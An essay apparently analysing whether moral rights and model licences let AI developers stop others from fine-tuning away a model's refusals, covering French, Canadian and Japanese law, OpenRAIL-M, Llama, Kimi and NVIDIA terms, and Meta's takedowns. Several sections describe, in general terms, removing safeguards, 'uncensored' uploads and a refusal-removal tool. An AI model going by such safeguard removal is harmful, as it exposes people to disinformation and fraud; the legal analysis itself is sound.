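Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), a classic article in the economics of law, sorts rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can override the right if they pay whatever compensation a court sets. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the sale even if both sides want it.

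In Canada and the UK, the right of integrity is partly inalienable and partly like property that can be sold. A publisher can't buy the right from an author and use it to sue other people who mangle the book, but it can pay the author for a waiver and then mangle the book itself.

In France, authors can't hand over, generally and in advance, the power to decide what changes to make to their work. The Cour de cassation held this in 2003, in a case about an advertisement for the restaurant chain Flunch that had turned the song "On va s'aimer" into "On va fluncher". The songwriters had signed a contract that allowed adaptations. French authors can still approve a particular change once they know what it is.

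The difference matters to any company whose employees create something. The company can ask them to waive their right to object to what it does with their work, but a waiver doesn't give the company their right to object to what others do with it. The company would have that right only if the law treated it as the author.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss why a legal system might forbid a sale. Someone who sells land to a polluter harms the neighbours, who have no say in the price. The collectors in Hansmann and Santilli's example are in the same position as these neighbours. A ban can also protect people from their own bad decisions, which is closer to the argument about weak bargaining power.

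### Objections to the right

Where the law permits waivers, people with bargaining power ask for them. Canadian companies commonly put them in employment contracts. In Japan, where lawyers doubt that an author can give up moral rights altogether, contracts often contain a promise not to exercise them. Hansmann and Santilli point out that the right still helps authors in these countries, because those who say nothing keep their protection and a buyer who wants it removed has to ask. Snow had signed nothing about ribbons, so this default would have helped him.

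Critics also object to giving authors so much say over what counts as harm. The legal scholar David Simon calls the strongest version of moral rights "solipsistic", because the author can forbid any use that offends him, whatever anyone else thinks. C4SIF's *Moral Rights Another IP Abomination* (2026), a post on a blog that campaigns against intellectual property, quotes Simon as saying that only a few countries go this far but that the sentiment is widespread in moral rights theory. One answer is to require the author's view to be reasonable, as the Ontario judge did. Snow still won under that test, although a respected artist disagreed with him.

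In *Against Moral Rights* (2009), Amy Adler argues that the right of integrity harms art, because artists need to be able to modify and even destroy existing works. Adler also argues that the law protects an old-fashioned idea of art that many contemporary artists have rejected. In 2003, for example, Jake and Dinos Chapman exhibited a set of Goya's etchings of war on which they had painted the heads of clowns and puppies. A perpetual right of integrity could let an artist's distant descendants block work like this.

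Adler's argument seems stronger for works that people can copy. When the Pittsburgh airport repainted Calder's mobile, nobody could see it as he had made it. A colour broadcast of *The Asphalt Jungle* gave viewers another version without taking away the original. The best reply is that the new version still carries the director's name and may be the only one most people see, but a clear label would partly solve that problem.

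### Special rules for software

People buy a painting mainly to look at it, so they rarely need to change it, but software users need to fix bugs, close security holes and make the software work with new machines. A programmer who could veto these changes would be a serious nuisance, so several countries have narrowed or removed the right of integrity for software.

French law gives programmers a weaker right of integrity than novelists. Under Article L121-7, as translated by French Business Law, the author of software can oppose changes by someone who has acquired the right to modify it only if the changes harm the author's honour or reputation. The author also can't withdraw the software from circulation after a change of heart, as other authors can under French law. A contract can give the author more protection than this, but not less.

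The exception may not cover everything packaged with the software. Blocman (2000), in *Legal Nature of a CD-ROM*, reports a dispute over a video game whose publisher had re-edited the video scenes and added new ones without the original creator's agreement. The appeal court in Versailles treated the game as a collective work, made under the publisher's direction, in which no contributor had a separate right over the whole. But the creator of the original scenes kept the moral right in them and won 75,000 francs, even though the publisher argued that the footage was unusable as it stood.

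Belgium reaches much the same position as France through different rules. Belgian authors can normally oppose any modification, and a general waiver of their future rights is void. But for computer programs, the law refers to Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, so a programmer has to show harm to honour or reputation.

The UK goes furthest, excluding computer programs from the right of integrity altogether. A British programmer who has sold the copyright in a program therefore can't use the right to object to anything the buyer does to it.

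Japan's right of integrity lets authors object to changes made against their will without proving harm to their reputation. Japanese law also treats an employer as the author of a program that its employees write in the course of their work, unless they have agreed otherwise, so a software company can hold the right itself. But the Copyright Act permits changes that are necessary to make a program run on a computer that couldn't otherwise run it, or to make it run more effectively. This exception clearly covers a customer who adapts an accounting program to a new operating system, but much less clearly covers someone who makes a program do something its author never intended.

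## Could the right of integrity stop someone from fine-tuning a model?

In the invented case, B downloads A's model, trains it to stop refusing requests for disinformation, and uploads the result for C and everyone else to use. A might invoke the right of integrity because it binds people who have no contract with the author. No court appears to have applied the right to a model's weights, so any answer must be inferred from cases about songs, films and ordinary software.

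A has the best chance under French law, because France has the broadest version of the right of integrity. Suppose B lives in Lyon and uploads the model to a website with French users.

### Who would hold the right in France?

An integrity claim needs a protected work, and weights may well not be one, although *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent. The rest of the argument assumes that a French court would accept the weights as a work.

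The court would also have to decide what kind of work the weights were. Begoña Gonzalez Otero notes in *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* (Wolters Kluwer) that people have called machine-learning models "learning algorithms", "AI computer programs" and "software 2.0", without agreeing on a technical definition. The classification matters in France, where the right of integrity is weaker for software than for other works.

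A's employees have a more obvious claim to the right than A does. *Article L113-9 of the French Intellectual Property Code* automatically gives employers the economic rights in software that their staff write, but it doesn't mention moral rights (French Business Law). In 2016 the Cour de cassation held that employing an author does not give a company the author's moral right. A studio had supplied photographs of watches for a catalogue, and the watchmaker reused them a year later on bus stops and in magazines. The appeal court thought that the studio held the moral right, but the Cour de cassation held that it belonged to the photographer, who was not a party to the case (The 1709 Blog, 2016).

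A's best argument relies on a special rule for collective works. The French code, as published by Legifrance, defines a collective work as one created on the initiative of a person or company that publishes it under its own direction and name. The contributions must also merge into a whole in which no contributor has a separate right. The Cour de cassation (2012) held that whoever initiates a collective work has the moral right in it, even if the initiator is a company. It overturned a lower court's decision to reject a claim by a company called SDFA on the ground that SDFA wasn't a creator.

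A large language model seems to fit the definition of a collective work. A started the project and released the model under its own name, and nobody can tell which weights came from the data team and which from the people who wrote the sample answers. But A would have to avoid claiming to be the model's author. Tridim, founded by a professor of medicine and a computer engineer (The 1709 Blog, 2015), asked the courts to recognise two of its programs as collective works. The appeal court held that Tridim was their sole author because its members had developed them, but the Cour de cassation (2015) overturned that ruling because a company can't be an author. A could therefore hold an author's moral right in its model without being the model's author.

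This result is odd if moral rights protect an author's personality. The 1709 Blog (2012) gives the opposing argument that a company coordinating a collective work is not an author in the ordinary sense, so it cannot have rights tied to a human creator. The Cour de cassation rejected that argument in the SDFA case. Its later decisions don't clearly change this, because the Tridim case was about who can be an author and the watch case about the effect of employment.

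If a court did not treat the model as a collective work, the right would belong to individuals, possibly hundreds of them. Those with the best claim to the model's refusals might be contractors rather than A's employees. Developers often pay contractors to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind the contractors prefer. Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland, in an email quoted by Tilman (2025), suggests that this feedback might count as human creative input if the raters use their own judgment rather than just apply fixed rules. He adds that the argument fails when another model supplies the feedback. On this view, a contractor might be able to object to B's fine-tune even if A could not.

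A doesn't have to be French. Under Article L111-5 of the *Intellectual Property Code*, foreigners can claim French rights in software if their own country protects software by French authors, subject to international treaties.

### Is a fine-tuned model a modification?

B probably couldn't defeat an integrity claim by arguing that fine-tuning changed only a copy and left A's own file unchanged. Turner had also left the original of *The Asphalt Jungle* intact, and the Versailles court still treated the colour version as a modification.

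If someone publishes only an adapter, it is harder to say what they have modified, because the adapter contains none of A's weights and does nothing until a user combines it with them. An adapter is a bit like replacement pages for a novel. The reader who inserts them makes the altered copy, usually in private. A court might hold the publisher of the pages responsible for encouraging this, but the claim would be less direct.

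Running the weights without the developer's separate filter probably modifies neither the weights nor the filter. The Cour de cassation (2023) held that separating a song's words from its music does not necessarily violate the author's moral right, because they belong to different genres and can exist separately. A filter and a set of weights are at least as easy to separate, but a recipient can remove refusals that the developer has trained into the weights only by changing the model.

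B could also argue that a refusal is part of how the model functions, not something its authors expressed. Gonzalez Otero thinks that even if copyright protected a model as a program, it would cover only the specific arrangement of its algorithms, and anyone could use its functionality. A objects to the model now answering requests it used to refuse, not to the changed numbers themselves. A could reply that its staff shaped the chatbot's manner and limits as deliberately as a novelist shapes a character, but A needs the same argument to claim copyright in the weights, and it has the same weaknesses here.

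### Whose reputation does B's version harm?

A's licence lets people fine-tune the model, so if weights are software, B can probably rely on the weaker French rule for programs, which requires the holder of the right to show harm to honour or reputation. In French Business Law's translation, that rule refers to an "assignee" of the right to modify, so a court would have to extend it to someone with only a licence. Someone who fine-tuned leaked weights might be in a worse position than B. That person never acquired any right to modify them, so the ordinary French rule, which requires no proof of harm, might apply.

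The case about the Flunch restaurant advertisement gives some idea of what harm might mean. The Cour de cassation (2009) upheld a ruling that the harm came mainly from the impression that the songwriters had willingly taken part in an advertisement that ran for three years. The appeal court had found nothing vulgar or insulting in the new lyrics. Each songwriter received €15,000.

B's choice of name therefore matters a good deal. Some users may blame A for what the model produces if B uploads it under A's name followed by "uncensored", as people often do so that others can find it, but few people will suppose that A was involved if the name is unrelated. The legal scholar Mélanie Clément-Fontaine made a similar argument about the GPL, a widely used free-software licence that requires people to identify their changes. According to *Droit d'auteur vs. free software?* (Engelfriet, 2003), she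 argued that this requirement prevents harm to the original author's moral rights. She may be too optimistic, because a news story about a chatbot that helps fraudsters will probably mention whose model it came from, however clearly B has labelled the changes.

Clément-Fontaine also notes that software authors in France keep the right to be named on their work. If B left out every mention of A's engineers, the engineers might have a valid complaint, but the natural remedy would be to add their names to the model they object to.

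The engineers might have a stronger claim based on honour than on reputation. In the Canadian geese case, Michael Snow's own view of the ribbons counted because it was reasonable. Someone who had spent a year teaching a model not to help stalkers could reasonably feel dishonoured by a version that does, even if nobody else connected the two. It is much less clear that A, as a company, has any honour apart from its reputation.

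### Using a model for a bad purpose

C doesn't change B's model, and someone who gets disinformation out of A's original with a cleverly worded request doesn't change that model either. A right to object to changes doesn't obviously apply to either of them.

French law may let authors object to some uses of an unaltered work. In its reply to Gaubert (2003), a written question from a member of the French parliament, the culture ministry rejected any measure that would stop employed authors from opposing uses that go against their convictions. Courts don't have to follow the ministry's opinion, but the Flunch judgment lists use and distribution, as well as changes, among the things an author can't leave entirely to a buyer's discretion.

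Even so, C's conduct is unlike the uses that have led to lawsuits. People who saw the Flunch advertisement heard the song, whereas readers of C's fake articles never see the weights and usually can't tell which model produced the text. C is using the model much as a forger uses a printing press, and letting the designer of the press object would extend the right considerably.

The right might be more useful against the website that hosts B's upload. Huston's heirs could sue the television channel La Cinq over the colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, even though La Cinq hadn't colourised it. By analogy, a French court could order a website to remove an altered model that it offers to the public, even if nobody identified B.

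### The same dispute in Canada

Canada is a better example than the UK of a system that allows waivers, because the UK's right of integrity doesn't cover computer programs. Canada also has no obvious equivalent of the French rule that lets a company hold the moral right in a collective work.

A's engineers, rather than A, would probably hold any right of integrity in the model, and many would have waived it in their employment contracts. A would have asked for the waiver to protect itself, but the waiver could also help B because it normally extends to people whom A has licensed to use the model.

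B might lose this defence by breaking the licence. But the engineers would still have to bring the case and provide objective evidence of harm to their own honour or reputation. Most people who build language models are unknown to the public, which makes harm to reputation hard to prove.

Canadian authors can also waive their moral rights in part, as Bornfreund explains in *Creative Commons Canada and the Moral Right of Integrity* (2005). A could therefore ask its engineers to waive all their moral rights except the right to object when outsiders remove safeguards. This would preserve the claim against B, but A would depend on its current and former engineers to pursue it.

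Canadian law explicitly lets an author object when someone uses a work in association with a product, service, cause or institution in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation. If an extremist group advertised a chatbot as the work of a well-known researcher, that researcher might have a claim. C, who never mentions the model, would probably be safe.

### Open licences and permission in advance

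A developer that invites everyone to modify its model seems to have given up any objection to what they do. Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes widely used licences for sharing creative work, has faced the same problem. Its discussion page *4.0/Moral rights* reproduces the clause in version 3.0 of its licences, from 2007, that forbade users to distort or mutilate a work in a way that would harm the author's honour or reputation. In countries such as Japan, where any adaptation might violate the right of integrity, the author gave up that right as far as necessary to allow adaptations.

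Some people feared that the clause would turn moral rights into a contractual promise, binding users even where the law gave authors no such rights. They recommended the US version of the licence, which omitted it. In version 4.0, the author instead "waives and/or agrees not to assert" moral rights, but only to the extent possible and only as far as users need to exercise the licence. *A little more on defamation and CC BY* (2019), a blog post about academic publishing, considers what this would mean if someone maliciously rewrote the blogger's work. The blogger assumes that a moral-rights claim would fail, because the licence has to waive the right to object to derogatory treatment in order to permit modifications.

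While drafting version 4.0 of its licences, Creative Commons considered a proposal to let authors end a licence by sending a notice to anyone whose use they found prejudicial to their honour or reputation. The objection was that authors would be giving everyone permission and then withdrawing it from people they disliked. Creative Commons didn't adopt the proposal.

A waiver like the one in version 4.0 should generally work in Canada, but in France it probably wouldn't cover harmful changes. The Flunch songwriters won even though their contract allowed parodies of their lyrics and they had been paid in full. An open licence is even less specific than that contract, because it lets strangers make changes that nobody has yet thought of. If the contract did not bind the songwriters, a free public licence probably wouldn't bind A's engineers.

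The French rule for software largely protects harmless changes, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own medical notes would face little risk. But if a court decided that weights were not software, the model's authors could object even to harmless fine-tunes unless they had approved each one. Approving each one would be unworkable for a model family as large as Qwen.

### What would inalienability add?

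A needs a right that binds strangers, but that right doesn't have to be inalienable. French Business Law's *Article L111-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code* describes the author's right as "enforceable against all", and this applies to both moral rights and economic rights, which authors can sell. Inalienability mainly helps authors with little bargaining power, and A is rarely in that position.

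Inalienability can even work against A. A cannot buy the right from its engineers, and in France the engineers cannot give A a reliable promise that they will never object. Suppose A sold a version without refusals to an army. An engineer who had left over the decision might claim that it harmed their honour, and a clause in an old employment contract might not stop them.

Inalienability would be valuable to a developer that sold its model outright. Suppose a small, safety-minded company sells all its copyrights to a larger one, which then removes the model's safeguards. If the small company had initiated the model as a collective work under French law, it might still hold the moral right and be able to object. This is the closest parallel to Huston's position, but it is very different from the ordinary problem of an anonymous upload.

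### Should developers get a new right?

Legislators could give developers a "sui generis" right designed for models, meaning a special right outside the existing categories. In 2020 a committee of the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group, published a paper on the idea called "SUI Generis Right for Trained AI Models". According to Kaufmann's summary, the paper examined copyright, patents and trade secrets, then proposed something like the EU's database right. That would be an ordinary economic right, which a company could sell. EU law had no special right in AI systems as of September 2026, according to Chambers.

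A right closer to integrity might let a developer object when someone publishes a version of its model without a safeguard that the developer has documented. The right would bind B and the website whether or not they had accepted A's licence, and it would avoid the question of who wrote the weights. The French rule on collective works shows that the law can give a company this kind of power. There is also an economic argument for the right, similar to the one Hansmann and Santilli make for artists. A notorious derivative could damage the reputation of A's other models, and A has no contract with most of the people who might make one. Victims of disinformation or fraud usually can't do anything about the model itself, so A would also protect them by enforcing the right.

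That last argument is weaker than it looks because A would put its own reputation first. A might ignore a dangerous derivative that nobody associated with it, and sue over a harmless one that embarrassed it or competed with its products.

Gonzalez Otero sees no justification for a special right in machine-learning models, partly because developers can already control access to them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 by keeping it on its own computers. This doesn't help a developer that has already published its weights, although the developer could have chosen not to publish them.

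A right that follows every copy also creates problems for people who acquire a copy later. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) examines licence terms attached to software and digital music that limit what buyers can do with them. A servitude is a restriction that binds later owners as well as the first. The law has traditionally accepted servitudes on land but disfavoured them on movable goods (Madisonian, *Mobblog on Servitudes*, 2008). One practical difference is that a buyer of land can usually look up the restrictions in a public register, whereas someone who downloads a model five generations removed from A's may not know which safeguards A put into the original.

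Safety researchers would have particular reason to worry about a right of integrity. They sometimes remove a model's refusals to find out how it could be misused, and may publish the altered model so that others can check their results. A developer that disliked the findings could claim that the altered model harmed the developer's reputation. An exception for research would help only if researchers could be confident in advance that it covered them.

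Some refusals also should be removed. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. DeepSeek could have described this as the removal of a safeguard. A court could require the developer's objection to be reasonable, as the Ontario judge did with Snow's, but most disputes would never reach a judge. Few hobbyists could afford to defend a lawsuit, and a website that received a complaint would have good reason to delete the model before any court ruled.

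A safer version of the right would apply only to published models and would protect only a short list of safeguards against serious harm, chosen by the legislature. But if the law decides which safeguards people must leave in place, there is little reason to let only the developer enforce them.

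## What do AI model licences forbid, and what happens when the terms are broken?

A developer can use a licence to limit what people do with its weights, without waiting for a new legal right. Traditional open-source licences don't allow such limits, because the Open Source Definition, the standard most programmers accept, does not let a licence restrict use in any particular field. Anyone who publishes a model under the MIT licence, for example, has to let a propagandist use it on the same terms as a hospital. Some developers have therefore written licences that forbid particular uses.

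### From ethical guidelines to OpenRAIL-M

The idea of a responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, dates from 2018, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2020, made the most detailed early case for it. Companies had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. A licence gave researchers with doubts about a model an option between publishing it with no enforceable limits on its use and withholding it, as OpenAI initially did with the full version of GPT-2 in 2019.

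Many of the paper's sample clauses dealt with the weaknesses of a particular model. One model wrote captions for photographs and always produced a caption, even for objects that were not in its training data. The sample clause forbade using it to identify things for visually impaired people, who could be harmed by a wrong caption. Another model forecast the weather from data on the northeastern US, and its clause forbade using it anywhere else.

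The licences that became widely used were broader. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released a language model called BLOOM under a licence that forbade uses such as spreading verifiably false information or predicting whether a person will commit a crime. BigScience and the group behind the RAIL idea then produced a reusable version, OpenRAIL-M. "Open" means that people can freely use, change and share the model, including for profit, if they respect the restrictions, and "M" stands for model. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a version of this licence in August 2022, and its popularity did much to spread the licence.

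### How the restrictions pass to derivatives

Suppose A had published its model under OpenRAIL-M. B could fine-tune the model and sell the result under a licence of its choice, but B would have to include A's use restrictions in that licence as an enforceable provision and require its users to comply with them. If C then changed B's model and shared the result, C would have the same duties, so in principle the restrictions apply to every later model derived from A's.

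The licence defines derivatives broadly. They include fine-tuned models and new models trained on the licensed model's outputs to perform similarly, even though these new models contain none of the original weights.

This arrangement is looser than the GPL's, which generally requires people who share a changed program to use the GPL again. B has to preserve only the restrictions. But the arrangement depends on everyone who shares the model passing those restrictions on, and in the invented case B uploads the model without the licence, so C never agrees to anything.

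Even if B attaches the right terms, it is unclear who can enforce them. In the blog post *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, supposes that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He can't tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model would have to. He also can't tell whether that company's duty to "require" its users to comply means warning violators, threatening them or taking them to court.

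Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could let victims of a violation sue. Such a licence would also make the model riskier to build on, and companies with many other models to choose from might avoid it.

### Four licences compared

The table compares OpenRAIL-M and Meta's Llama 4 licence with the licences for two major releases from mid-2026, Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer. Kimi K3 is a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Muse Glimmer is a much smaller model that Meta released under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

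| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when sharing or selling a changed model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | A list of harmful or risky uses, such as harmful disinformation and medical advice | Pass on the use restrictions, include the licence and mark changed files |
| Llama 4 | A long acceptable use policy, and no rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" |
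| Kimi K3 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement before any commercial use | Display "Kimi K3" in products above a certain size |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | None based on purpose | Include the licence, mark changed files and keep existing notices |

OpenRAIL-M and the Llama licence regulate what people do with the model, but the Llama policy has some unexpected gaps. For example, Meta's terms give a company in Paris no rights to run the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, but its staff can still use products that others have built on them.

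Kimi K3's distinctive terms are about money and credit. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot AI's previous model, K2, had an MIT licence with one added duty, which was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Moonshot kept that duty for K3 and added another for companies that sell access to models. Such a company has to negotiate with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. C's network of fake news sites would not breach either term unless it grew into a very large business.

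Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) also depends on revenue, giving no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Users have to check the particular release, rather than the brand, to know what they may do with a model. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that surveyed vendors' terms in September 2026, adds that renting a model through a cloud company doesn't remove the duties in the original licence.

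Meta has moved to looser terms, at least for one model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model's release under Apache 2.0 on 10 August. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology group OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" because they contain no commercial restrictions. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) presents the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3. Apache 2.0 has no term that forbids using Muse Glimmer for disinformation.

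### What licences demand of people who fine-tune

**Bans on modification.** A developer can forbid any change to the model. Contractor and colleagues list this among the ordinary restrictions in commercial software licences, but it is rare for open-weight models because people download the weights largely to adapt them. Some developers use a Creative Commons licence with a "no derivatives" term. The current version lets people adapt the work in private but not share the result, which is sensible because the developer would almost never find out about a private fine-tune.

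**Some licences forbid using a model to improve rival models**, which protects the developer's business. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Henderson and Lemley found a similar term in the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and NVIDIA has put one in a licence for its own models. Developers very often do what these terms forbid. Stanford researchers built a small chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning Llama on answers from an OpenAI model, although OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. Many other projects did the same, including GPT4All.

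Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models in July 2024, with the release of Llama 3.1. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the two licences line by line and found that the ban was gone and the wording on branding was tighter. Anyone who used Llama 3.1 to improve another model and then released that model had to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

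A licence can require users to keep a model's safeguards in place, which is the contractual version of what A wanted from the right of integrity. Under the NVIDIA Open Model License, a person who disables or weakens a safety guardrail automatically loses all rights under the licence, unless they add a substantially similar guardrail that suits their use. The exception is reasonable, because a company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about medicines may need to loosen its refusals and add a different check. But the company must guess whether NVIDIA would consider the new check similar enough, and it loses its rights to the model if it guesses wrong.

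OpenRAIL-M restricts what people do with a model but does not require them to preserve its refusals. If A had used OpenRAIL-M, B could have trained the refusals out without breaking the licence.

NVIDIA seems to be moving away from this kind of term. In April 2025 an NVIDIA (2025) licence still forbade anyone to bypass a guardrail. The company later removed the guardrail terms from the licence for one of its Nemotron language models, after users objected that they might lose their rights without warning, according to a short post on a community site, *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*. The NVIDIA (2026) Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April, describes its purpose as permissive use.

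**Naming and pass-on duties** apply when someone shares the changed model or builds a product on it. Examples are OpenRAIL-M's pass-on clause, Llama's naming rule and Kimi's display rule. These duties are the easiest to check, because anyone who looks at the model's page can see if a licence or name is missing.

Naming requirements can harm the developer's reputation, because they link its brand to every derivative, including ones like B's. Under Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, people own the modifications they make, as between them and Meta, so Meta's brand appears on thousands of models that it didn't make and doesn't own.

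### How common are use restrictions?

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues checked the licences that uploaders had listed for models on Hugging Face. Of the 174,163 models with a licence, 41,700 (24%) had a RAIL. Only Apache was more common. The number of models with a RAIL had grown from 209 in September 2022 to 4,035 in January 2023, then about tenfold over the next year.

Many of these models were derived from Stable Diffusion, so the figure partly reflects one company's choice of licence. RAILs came fourth when the researchers ranked licences by downloads rather than number of models.

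*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) later covered a larger set of 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, so roughly 79,000 models would have use restrictions.

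The number of restricted models had nearly doubled, which the paper describes as increasing adoption, but their share had halved. The share may have fallen even further, because the 2025 paper counts every licence with use restrictions as a RAIL, whereas the 2024 figure left out another 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence.

The restrictions are fairly similar from one licence to another. The 2024 study sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types, and nearly all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The researchers also built a website where developers could assemble a licence from a menu. In 14 months people used it to make 308 licences, most often choosing restrictions on deception, illegal activity and malware. They were least likely to choose restrictions on uses that could injure or kill someone, perhaps because it is harder to imagine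 a text generator causing such harm.

Several of the most successful open-weight model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, had no use restrictions from the start. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, dropped its restrictions later. The licence for its V2 and V3 models prohibited harmful uses, but in January 2025 it released the reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. DeepSeek said it had written its own licence to follow industry practice, but had found that a non-standard licence could be harder for developers to understand. This is plausible, though the MIT licence also suited a company trying to get people to adopt its models as quickly as possible. DeepSeek also expressly invited people to train other models on R1's outputs, which OpenAI and others forbade for the outputs of their own models.

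### Meta's takedown notices

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone leaked them, and they spread through file-sharing networks.

Meta responded with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains. One notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, concerned a project on the software site GitHub. Meta alleged that most or all copies of the project infringed its copyright in the same way, so GitHub acted against all 403 repositories, including the original.

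A person who receives a DMCA notice can contest it with a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has started a legal action. A notice is easy to send, but an owner who receives a counter-notice must go to court to keep the material down. In this case, Meta would have had to claim in court that it held copyright in the weights. A draft counter-notice circulating online argued that Meta had no copyright in them because weights are functional.

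According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up because the model had spread widely and people had begun to contest the notices. Meta released Llama 2 to the public in July 2023.

Meta still makes some legal threats. Heretic is a free program that removes refusals from language models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a post on the discussion site Reddit, reports that the project took down its Llama derivatives after receiving a notice from a company representing Meta. The summary dates from May 2026 or earlier and is this report's only source for the event, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, a notice was enough to make an identifiable project remove its uploads, but people who already had the program could still make the same changes to Llama themselves. The project also set up a copy of its software on a German site and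 planned others.

### Sexual images, a military chatbot and a coding assistant

Open image models provide the clearest examples of people breaking use restrictions on a large scale. Henderson and Lemley report that almost all of these models come with terms that would prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent. People have used Stable Diffusion and its derivatives to make such images anyway, and no developer has sued over it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered such images, but to enforce public law rather than the licence terms.

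Many people who make derivatives of image models are hobbyists. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 of them in the US for *Policy or Community?*, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist. They generally supported rules against obvious harms, but had no clear way to check whether a model was safe and weren't sure how much responsibility was theirs and how much was the original developer's. They learned what was acceptable mainly from other model makers rather than from formal policies. Twelve of the 19 shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, where the original developer would be unlikely to see them.

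Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use. In 2024 researchers in China, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had little prospect of winning a case against the Chinese army in a Chinese court. A few days after the press reported the story that November, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The ban was therefore still useful to Meta, because it could grant exceptions to customers who cared about having permission.

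The dispute over Kimi K2.5 was between its developer, Moonshot, and Cursor, which makes a popular coding assistant. In March 2026 Cursor launched a new model without mentioning that it had started from K2.5. Users soon worked this out, and Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed it on X, adding that K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model.

K2.5's licence had the same display rule as K2's. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, notes that Cursor had reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue the previous November. That is about $83 million a month, four times the threshold, so the public licence apparently required Cursor to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently. But Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and described its access to the model, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement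 can replace the terms of a public licence, so there may have been no breach. Digital Applied still considered the question unresolved in May. In either case, Moonshot got public credit for the model without going to court.

Licence terms also disappear without anybody deciding to break them. The best measurement of this is in the study of Hugging Face by Laufer and colleagues, which found that the licences of 15% of parent and child models didn't match. That figure can't be read as a rate of violations, because someone who fine-tunes an OpenRAIL-M model may lawfully choose another licence as long as it includes the use restrictions, and a label on a web page doesn't show whether the new licence includes them. An uploader can also keep the right label and use the model for fraud.

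### Why has nobody sued?

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. That still appears to be true in December 2026.

Vague drafting is part of the explanation. Contractor and colleagues cite a licence for the data format JSON, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most people can persuade themselves that they aren't doing evil. The newer revenue-based licences also have gaps, though they look more exact. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to an open-source mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether the display rule for Kimi K2 would apply to someone who only used the model to clean up a dataset and then trained a different model on it. Duan also couldn't tell what counted as a derivative work, or how to count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense the model.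 Not every term is vague, though, since a sexual image of a classmate clearly breaks a rule against harassment.

The difficulty of detecting violations is a more serious obstacle. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for checking whether people obey use restrictions as severely lacking. A program can search public code for a model's name, but the search doesn't show what someone is doing with the model. Contractor and colleagues contrast an online photograph, whose owner may find copies with a search, with spelling-correction software, which leaves no obvious trace in a finished letter. A language model is more like the spelling software. Meta asks the public to report violations of its Llama 4 policy, which is sensible but depends on somebody outside the company noticing them. But the difficulty of detection doesn't explain why developers fail to act against models that people openly advertise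 as uncensored, or against well-known websites for making sexual images.

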